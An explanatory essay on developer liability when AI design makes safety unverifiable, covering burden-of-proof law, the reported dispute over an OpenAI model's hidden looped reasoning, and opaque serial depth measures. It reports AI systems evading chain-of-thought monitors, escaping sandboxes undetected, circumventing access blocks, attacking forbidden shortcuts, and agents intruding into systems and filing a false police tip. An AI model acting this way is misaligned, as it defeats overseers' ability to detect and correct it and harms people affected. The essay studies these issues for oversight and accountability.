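# Should AI developers answer for design choices that make safety impossible to verify?

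## What it means for a developer to bear the burden of proof

In a legal dispute, the party with the burden of proof has to prove the disputed point, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, that burden usually falls on the injured person, who has to show what went wrong inside a system someone else built. How much anyone can show depends partly on the developer's decisions, such as how the system produces its outputs, what it records while it runs, and who may inspect the data it learned from. Some legal scholars and official advisers in Europe have proposed that developers carry more of the burden when such decisions leave others without proof.

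*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through an invented accident of this sort. A delivery drone is landing in a suburb on a windy, cloudy day when a child next door hears it and runs towards it. The drone does not properly abort its landing, hits and seriously injures the child, loses stability and crashes into a parked car. The obstacle detector may have missed the child, perhaps because of mislabelled training data. The control software may have reacted too late, the weather may have worsened after take-off, or an attacker may have interfered with the sensors.

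If the family sues, what its expert witness can find out depends on how the developer built the drone. If one component detects obstacles and passes a list of them to another that plans the flight, the expert can look for the child on the list. If the child is missing, the detector probably failed. Otherwise, the expert can check the planned path, the wind readings and the rotor speeds. But the developer may instead have trained a single end-to-end model that turns raw sensor readings directly into rotor commands, leaving no intermediate record that a person could read. The expert may then find correlations between possible causes and the crash but no clear causal link, even if the manufacturer hands over everything it has. The manufacturer is hardly better placed, since the creators of an opaque model often cannot work out how its parts combined to form a decision. The court still has to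 rule for one side, even though neither can show why the drone continued its landing.

### Three reasons why nobody can check

A safety property is a claim about how a system will or will not behave that is relevant to whether it causes harm. For example, "the drone breaks off its landing whenever a person enters the landing zone" is a safety property. A safety property is unverifiable if an outsider, with the access and methods available, can neither confirm nor refute it. An unverifiable property can still be true, so the drone with the unreadable model may be the safest on the market.

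Sometimes nobody yet knows how to check whether a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how, in 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Testing has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. No developer chose to lack a reliable check, but these companies did choose to release their models without one.

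In other cases the evidence exists, but its owner keeps it secret. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives an example. Two self-driving cars collide at a spot where such cars would normally signal to each other which one goes first, and the owner of one car refuses to disclose its recording. Courts can deal with this secrecy by ordering the owner to produce the recording and holding a refusal against her.

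The experts then consider the same case, except that the car never recorded the data. This is the hard case because a court can't order a developer to produce data that never existed. The drone with the end-to-end model is hard for the same reason. Its developer hasn't hidden or destroyed evidence, but it chose a design that would never produce the evidence, possibly for good reasons. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more accurate models are harder to interpret, and greater accuracy would also help the drone protect children.

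A developer in this position may truthfully say that nobody knows how to read its model. Whether that excuses the developer depends on what else it could have built, and on how the alternatives compared in price and performance. If every workable design was equally unreadable, the developer is in the same position as the companies with the inconclusive weapons tests. But the developer chose an unreadable design over an available alternative if a competitor was already selling a drone that kept a readable list of obstacles.

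Developers make choices of this kind about an AI system's architecture, logging and training data. A developer may have a language model reason in internal numbers instead of written text, the kind of choice at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's Astra. A car maker may leave out the recorder that would have captured the seconds before a crash. A developer may also refuse to let outsiders see what a model learned from, or keep no record of where the material came from.

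### Burdens and standards

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given point in the proceedings. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced at the end. The Court used "burden of proof" for persuasion alone, and that sense matters most to a developer. The burden of production may shift several times during a trial, according to the Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide for judges, while the burden of persuasion generally stays with the plaintiff.

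*Schaffer*, a case about schooling, shows that the allocation of the burden can decide the outcome. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan that a Maryland school district offered him. The judge at the hearing put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then placed the burden on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents, and remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced. That remark is less reassuring for AI, because a design that has prevented the evidence from existing will probably leave the question unresolved.

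The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden of proof, is how convinced the court has to be. In American civil cases, the usual test is whether a claim is "more probably true than not true", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Burden of Proof*. Common-law countries generally require a probability above 50%. Most civil-law systems in Europe traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies notes.

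The standard of proof affects how often the burden decides a case. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that a defect in the drone caused the injury, and let *s* be the probability that the party with the burden has to exceed. If the family bears the burden, it wins only when *p* is greater than *s*. If the manufacturer bears it, the family wins unless 1 − *p* is greater than *s*, which means it wins whenever *p* is at least 1 − *s*. Moving the burden therefore changes the result whenever *p* is anywhere from 1 − *s* to *s*. With *s* at 50%, this happens only when *p* is exactly 50%. Under a stricter standard of, say, 90%, it happens whenever *p* is from 10% to 90%. Judges do not calculate like this, and where there is almost no evidence, there may be no sensible value to give *p*. The party with the burden then loses under either standard.

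### Three ways to make a developer answer

Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe* explains that under ordinary fault-based law in Europe, a victim has to prove damage, fault and a causal link between them. Product liability requires proof of a defect instead of fault. The family in the drone case can easily prove the damage, but struggles to prove either fault or a defect, and to prove the causal link.

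A rebuttable presumption, which is a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it, would help with that. The Expert Group would apply one to missing logs. Producers would have to build in logging where it is proportionate and the information is typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised. If the log does not exist, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log was needed to prove. In the collision, it would presume that the uncooperative owner's car signalled the other to go first and then went first itself. Victims would generally still have to prove what caused their harm. Not every product would need a log. The experts reject one for an AI-equipped doll because it would have to record children's conversations.

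Presumptions vary in force. The U.S. Code's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* sets a weak default for American federal courts, which shifts the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion. The Idaho Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a similar state rule, explains what this requires. The opposing party only has to offer enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist; otherwise, the court must treat the fact as proved. A drone maker might meet that requirement with an engineer's testimony and a few simulated landings.

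*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues for the heavier kind in copyright disputes over training data. The developer would have to persuade the court that its model is untainted, because only the developer controls the records of where the data came from. The proposal is based on American patent law, under which a manufacturer accused of using a patented process may have to prove, after a threshold showing by the plaintiff, that it used a different one. For AI in general, such rules remain mostly proposals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the damage, but the EU never adopted the directive, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) records.

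An adverse inference is a looser device, a conclusion that a judge or jury draws against a party because evidence it controlled is missing. *Liability Under Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1999) cites an English case of 1722 in which a goldsmith wrongfully kept a jewel from the plaintiff's ring. The jury was told to value the missing jewel as highly as it conceivably could. This makes sense because someone who makes evidence disappear probably has a reason to hide it. But remedies for lost evidence have mostly been limited to deliberate destruction or suppression, and the reasoning applies poorly to a developer who never created any evidence, because the lack of a log reveals little about what it would have contained. A presumption doesn't require guessing at those contents, because it can be based on who was better placed to preserve the proof.

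Courts could also treat the design choice itself as the wrong. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using a system's safety architecture and design choices as evidence that the developer breached its duty of care, by analogy with American law on defective designs. The claimant would still bear the burden of proof, but would have the easier task of showing that a reasonable developer would have built in the log or the readable step. Even this may take an expert, because a claimant alleging a design defect in the United States must show a reasonable alternative design, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out. That paper considers liability without proof of fault and private insurance as other options.

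Causation is the weak point of liability for design. The drone would presumably have hit the child even if it had kept a readable record, unless the family can show that a readable design would have exposed the flaw before sale. But the missing record did cause evidential damage, Porat and Stein's term for harm to someone's ability to prove a claim. They would make a party that negligently causes such damage pay compensation or, where appropriate, bear the burden of persuasion. They measure the loss by the fall in the claim's settlement value. To take invented figures and ignore legal costs, if a €1 million claim would have a 60% chance of success with the record but has only a 10% chance without it, the loss is about €500,000.

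A duty to prove safety before release would apply before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit, whatever the rule, comes only afterward. The developer would have to satisfy a regulator, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the evidence fell short, the system would stay off the market. This is a much larger burden than in a lawsuit because it covers everything the system might do in that use, rather than a single accident. In a lawsuit, the inconclusive results of the 2025 weapons tests would matter only after an attack. Under a duty to prove beforehand that a model gives novices no meaningful help, the same results would have kept the models off the market, unless the added safeguards made up for the shortfall in evidence.

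### Control over the evidence, and proving a negative

The argument for moving the burden to the developer is that the developer decides whether a record will exist, while the child's family has no say. Keeping a record would often cost little; the Expert Group expects that logging would not significantly raise the price of a self-driving car. If the family bears the burden, every gap in the record helps the developer, and the developer that records least is the hardest to sue. The Expert Group notes that European courts have already applied a similar idea in medical malpractice cases, where the party that controls the evidence, or ought to control it, usually has to produce it, and failing to do so counts against that party. The words "ought to" are useful for AI because they can cover records that a careful party would have made.

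One objection to reversing the burden is that it is difficult to prove a negative. The family needs to establish only one flaw, while the manufacturer may have to rule out every flaw in a model that its own engineers cannot read. The Expert Group concedes in a footnote that a reversed burden will typically be no easier for the defendant to meet than for the victim, since lawmakers tend to reverse it where they expect the victim's proof to fail. Careful developers may then lose along with careless ones, which would be unfair and would remove the rule's incentive to take care. Botero Arcila reports a related worry that under strict liability, developers would pay for accidents without collecting all of the benefits of their systems, and so might hold back even systems that reduce harm overall.

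The parents in *Schaffer* also relied on the control argument. They said it was unfair to make a litigant establish facts that only the other side knows. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, partly because Congress had already addressed the schools' advantage by letting parents see all the school's records on their child and obtain an independent evaluation, in some circumstances at public expense. This is a good answer when a developer withholds evidence, because opening the files and paying for an expert removes much of the reason for moving the burden. It doesn't help the family in the drone case, because their expert already had every file that existed.

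## OpenAI's Astra and the dispute over reasoning that is not written down

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had made widely available. About two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra does part of its reasoning internally, in a form people cannot read. Critics accused OpenAI of giving up one of the few ways to check what an AI system is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the design change was small and that written reasoning was becoming less reliable for other reasons. Whether OpenAI should answer for losing this check depends largely on whether he is right.

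### How a model reasons in text, and how it can reason without it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of blocks. Each block draws in information from earlier tokens and applies its own fixed calculation. After the last block, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. The software then adds that token to the text, and the process starts again at the first block.

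A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end well, and the model learns to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a model looking for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It writes down 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, then writes down 3 and 7 and checks both conditions.

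Inside the model, results move only from earlier blocks to later ones, and the last block's results can return to the first only as a written token. A long calculation therefore has to pass through readable text many times. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains that developers commonly have a second AI model check both the first model's actions and its written reasoning. The text may omit or misdescribe some of what happens inside the model, but developers have found it useful enough to rely on.

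A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, runs through the same blocks more than once before it produces a token. Raschka describes a small model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs through its 22 blocks twice for each token, which gives it 44 steps with the stored weights of 22 blocks. ByteDance's Ouro runs through 48 blocks four times, for 192 steps.

Suppose a calculation needs 440 of these steps in a row. A model that takes 22 steps per token needs at least 20 tokens to finish it, while one that takes 44 needs at least 10. Researchers call the longest run of computation between readable steps a model's opaque serial depth. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens, and so can an ordinary model with 44 different blocks.

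Developers are interested in looping because it takes less memory for the weights than doubling the number of blocks, with about the same amount of computation. Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Raschka cites research from September 2026 in which looped models needed roughly 7% to 18% less training computation to perform equally well. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, mentions studies with savings of 50% to 90%. The lower range is probably the better guide, because it comes from a comparison of models closely matched in size and computation per token. If it is right, OpenAI could have avoided looping with a noticeable but bearable increase in training computation.

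### The September dispute

The Information's report, published around 1 September, also said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep Astra's chain of thought readable, but the critics focused on the technique itself. The next day, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line, and quoted a 2025 paper.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Mikulik and many co-authors, 2025) described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for AI safety. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its written reasoning and other evidence. The paper said that monitorability might be fragile, and recommended that developers of the most advanced models "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT [chain of thought] monitorability". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. The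 paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice has since turned that request into a filing with regulators.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, made the most serious charge. He wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". It is unclear who set this redline. Under the 2025 recommendation, developers should weigh monitorability in their decisions, but a company could do that and still choose a looped model. To show that OpenAI had ignored the recommendation, a critic would need to know what the company considered before choosing Astra's design, and OpenAI has those records.

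Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm and feared that it would start a race among developers towards models that nobody can monitor. He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

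The reply doesn't confirm or deny that Astra loops. Kahn treats looping as established and reports that OpenAI researchers described limits on its use. Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed, and notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks. The difference may not matter much for monitoring. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a model with 32 blocks that runs twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 blocks that runs once. If so, the difficulty of monitoring depends on depth, and Pachocki had put a limit on that.

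Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the limit might be temporary, because OpenAI could have built a model with a "dial" for the number of loops, now set low but easy to turn up. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, but a looped model may run with more loops after little or no further training. Huginn, a small research model, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64. Extra loops are less certain to be worthwhile in large models, since the biggest looped models in the published research use only two to four.

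Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent it could set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the reported design "potentially reckless". He recalled that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

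### Harder to monitor, apparently better behaved

OpenAI published its own test results with the release, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests, it sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

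OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as the company intends. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and about 53% fewer on a matched set of tasks.

But OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and it had just found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less. Ignoring false alarms, the rate of flags is the true rate of serious misbehaviour multiplied by the share of it that shows in the text, so the rate of flags falls if either one falls. If, to use invented figures, the text revealed 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true rate would have fallen by about 30%, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one. There would be no improvement only if Astra's text revealed less than half the share that Sol's did.

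Other results depend on what the models did, so quieter reasoning can't explain the differences between them. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. When something blocked the models in a simulated workplace, such as a notice denying access, Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. In a broader set of office tasks, harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%.

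Together, the results make it likely that Astra behaves better than Sol, at least in tests. It is less clear how far this carries over to real use. OpenAI lists as a limitation that models can be aware they are being evaluated, and six days after release it added a clarification that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, but monitoring was also one of the ways to check whether the alignment had worked. Astra may therefore be an improvement that outsiders have more difficulty confirming.

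### What makes models harder to monitor

Astra's greater control over its written reasoning was a recent development. In a study published in March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when instructed to, and described their reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study with Pachocki among its senior authors, examined how two proxies for monitorability respond to a model's initial training on text, its architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data generated by other models. One proxy is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor cannot read steps that never appear. The other is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought when instructed.

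They found that unwritten reasoning improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Developers work constantly to lower this number. A plausible reason that this also improves unwritten reasoning is that a lot of human writing states a result without the working, and a model that predicts such writing well has to work out the result without writing down the steps.

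Reinforcement learning can increase controllability, and so can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The British institute came to a similar view from outside the companies. In May 2026 it published a report on how oversight might degrade, based on 25 expert interviews, and introduced it in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on had weakened in the institute's tests of new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

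The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models managed only those estimated at about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Astra itself is much faster than the student. The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

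Another test measured whether models could escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, without setting off an alarm. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unidentified newer model succeeded in 32%. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

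The monitor in this test saw only the models' actions, not their reasoning. The result therefore suggests how much protection would remain if chains of thought became less informative, but it is no evidence that they have. An earlier OpenAI study gives similar evidence, since monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

### How much of the loss is OpenAI's choice?

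If looping caused most of the decline, OpenAI chose a harder-to-check design when an alternative was available. But if better prediction and more reinforcement learning caused it, every developer that builds a stronger model makes the same choice, and the alternative is a weaker model.

Raschka doubts that looping hides much. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, but a better model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. In OpenAI's previous generation, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka sees no reason to think that Sol is so much less interpretable. He adds that OpenAI has hidden most of the reasoning text from users since its first reasoning model, so little has changed for them.

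This is a good argument against blaming short chains of thought on looping, but it is weaker as reassurance about monitoring. OpenAI's earlier study found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, so a model that writes less because it is more capable still leaves less for a monitor to read. Similarly, a student who hands in correct answers without showing any work may well have understood everything, but the examiner will find it harder to rule out copying.

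The evidence for the opposite view comes mainly from draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). The post shows a strong correlation between a model's perplexity and what it can later do without written reasoning, which supports Pachocki's claim that much of the trend has nothing to do with architecture. But draganover also argues that looping can add to the effect. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Astra's unwritten reasoning on one benchmark is about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models. Astra appears to be on trend in OpenAI's own analysis because OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the line.

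Leaving Astra out is the right way to test whether it departs from the earlier pattern, and the jump from six minutes to 40 in the British tests also looks like a break. But neither result isolates the effect of looping. The number of standard deviations measures a gap against the scatter of the earlier points, so even a modest gap produces a large number if those points lie close to the line. OpenAI also reports changes between Sol and Astra that are unrelated to looping, ranging from the composition of the training text to the grading in reinforcement learning.

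My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it put a percentage on each cause.

Scale and training probably explain most of the long decline, because it appears in models from more than one company and OpenAI's researchers can trace it to methods that all of them use. Architecture probably also contributed to Astra's sudden jump, but how much is unknown. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, with the same amount of compute, and compare what each can do without writing out its reasoning. Outsiders cannot run this test on Astra's design because they do not know it.

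A developer may also be responsible for failing to repair a loss of monitorability that it did not choose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The method uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable in different ways, such as through compression or through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. If this works on frontier models, "any developer would have had the same problem" becomes a poor excuse for a developer that never tried it. It might not work as well there, because a model taught to write informative text can still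 solve a 40-minute problem without writing any.

### Accountability when the reasoning is missing

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) draw on the events of 2026 to argue that AI that cannot be monitored undermines accountability, and that AI systems must not be made more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They begin with a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without permission. In one case, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

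Written reasoning would matter after such an incident because the server's records may show that an agent sent the tip, but the developer's responsibility may depend on why. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, believed that it was in a simulation, or recognised that it was exceeding its authority and carried on. These are different failures, but the agent's actions could be the same in all three cases. The findings on monitors given only actions support O'Keefe and Winter here, as does Wildeford's point about the Hugging Face investigation.

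The findings on causes make their principle harder to apply. If better prediction by itself makes models reason more without text, a strict ban on reducing scrutiny to gain capability would rule out nearly every stronger model, looped or not. A narrower ban on looping would be easy to get around, since a developer could reach the same depth by stacking more ordinary blocks. A rule could instead set a minimum level of measured monitorability and leave the design to the developer. This would treat equally opaque models the same way, but it would require better measurements than the two that Wang and colleagues call imperfect.

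Readable reasoning also helps with accountability only if someone outside the company can read it. OpenAI keeps most of it from users, so a person injured by Astra would need a court or regulator to obtain it. Neither could obtain reasoning that was never written down, just as neither could obtain the drone's missing record. If the injured person argued that OpenAI should have built a model with more readable reasoning, only OpenAI could run the comparison that would show whether the design made a difference.

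## Measuring how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A rule that penalises opaque designs needs a test of which designs are opaque. Opaque serial depth is a candidate test because it gives a looped model and an equally deep stack of ordinary blocks roughly the same score. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined it formally in March 2026, and researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published their own version in September.

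### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a model as a circuit, a diagram in which numbers flow along wires through simple operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The paper then marks the points that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit with no marked point between its start and end.

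Only operations that have to wait for each other add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up. A shallow model can therefore do a huge amount of work in parallel, but it can't carry out a long plan in which each step depends on the one before. Complexity theorists believe that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain problems of this kind, so a shallow model would have to write down some of its working to solve them.

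Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer has a depth of 2, because each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and then replaces any negative result with zero (1). The second layer has a depth of 4, because each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1). The output unit has a depth of 3, because it multiplies (1) and adds (2). The total depth is 9.

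Suppose the network runs ten times, and each output becomes the next input. The longest unreadable path is still 9 if people can read each output, but 90 if they can't, although the calculation is the same.

One complication is that many circuits can compute the same function, some of them wastefully long. The depth of a function *f* is therefore the smallest value that any circuit of reasonable size achieves:

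depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which are shallow only because they store every answer in advance. Finding the best circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds based on known circuits.

For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens, the bound is 4,490. Doubling the text's length adds only 8. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, has a bound of 11,662.

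Length matters so little because in a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer can use internal results from earlier tokens only if they come from lower layers. Every unreadable chain of computation therefore passes through the layers once and ends at the next written token.

A model that does latent reasoning can feed its final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. Each reasoning step then adds the depth of another full pass through the model. If Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, the bound on its depth would be about 4.5 million. A looped transformer falls between an ordinary transformer and a latent reasoning model, since its depth is multiplied only by the number of loops before each token. If a model can keep rereading and rewriting a memory that people can't read from one conversation to the next, its depth has no fixed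 limit.

### Which steps are readable

The number depends heavily on which points the researchers mark as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of "readable". They suggest checking whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or whether training pushed that information towards human language.

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the measurement depends on whether a model's intermediate states are readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the draft and a list of internal numbers for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the depth is at most 608,016 if these intermediate states are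 unreadable, 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If the states are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers restricted the internal numbers to convey only tokens the model gave a probability above 3%, and performance did not fall. Most of those tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or at something similar. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. These results are good but not conclusive evidence for the lower figure. In one exercise, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and then replaced it, so the final text omitted a step the model had needed.

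The Redwood version of *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test of readability with conditions on how the developer built the model. It calls a point "natural-language-rooted" if the model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images. The output may contain only tokens that got their meaning from that training, which rules out raw internal states and invented symbols. The developer also must not have changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, or adjusted the tokens during training as if they were continuous internal numbers.

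The condition about codes is meant to close a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in internal states, translate each state into text, and translate it back before the next step, so that every step nominally passed through English. Sheffield and colleagues still count this system as deep, because its training would have optimised the text to carry the internal state, whatever the words appeared to mean.

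These conditions depend only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model, so anyone with that information can work out the depth before training starts. Tests of monitorability need an existing model. Knowing the depth this early is an advantage for a legal rule, because a developer would know whether its design crossed a threshold before paying to train it.

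For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* internal numbers per token and *S* tokens of text, the Redwood researchers give this approximation, with the logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per token and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, which gives an estimated depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood's detailed count is 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. Much of the gap exists because Redwood lets a gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several of DeepMind's. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Redwood's researchers recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth, calculated in the same way.

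Researchers have found that, across models with publicly available weights, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If past trends continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Using looping to double it would produce three to four years of ordinary growth at once.

The Chinese models Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stand out for their depth. Kimi-K3 is deeper than its layers alone would make it because it carries an internal state from token to token. The researchers find this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep mainly because it repeats a small adjustment many times in every layer. Each adjustment involves only 16 numbers and nothing the model has learned, so no planning can be hidden there. The researchers attribute the high score to a flaw in their definition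 of depth.

### What depth leaves out

Depth limits how much a model could work out without writing it down. It does not show how much the model actually leaves unwritten, or whether the written part is honest. Suppose two developers train the same architecture, and one rewards the model for reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor. That model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, even though both models have the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a measure that works before training. Under their definition, a chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it.

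Depth also does not measure danger. DiffusionGemma is very deep under Redwood's conditions, which do not allow for internal numbers passed between drafts, yet it was about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model in the DeepMind tests. Image generators can also be deep, but Redwood would exempt them because developers do not train them for general reasoning. A shallow model can still do harm that takes little planning. Depth also does not capture some of the added risk when deep models start exchanging internal states instead of text, because many models can then work together unseen even if the longest path hardly changes.

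The case for using depth anyway is that the most worrying kinds of misconduct probably take many dependent steps. To copy itself to an unauthorised server, for example, a model would have to make a plan and revise it when something went wrong. A shallow model has to do at least part of that work in writing, where a monitor might notice it.

### Proposals for reporting depth and monitorability

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, has endorsed the principle behind the measure. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommends that developers publish evaluations of monitorability and treat it as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. It also recommends that, all else equal, they avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations until researchers can read internal states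 equally well.

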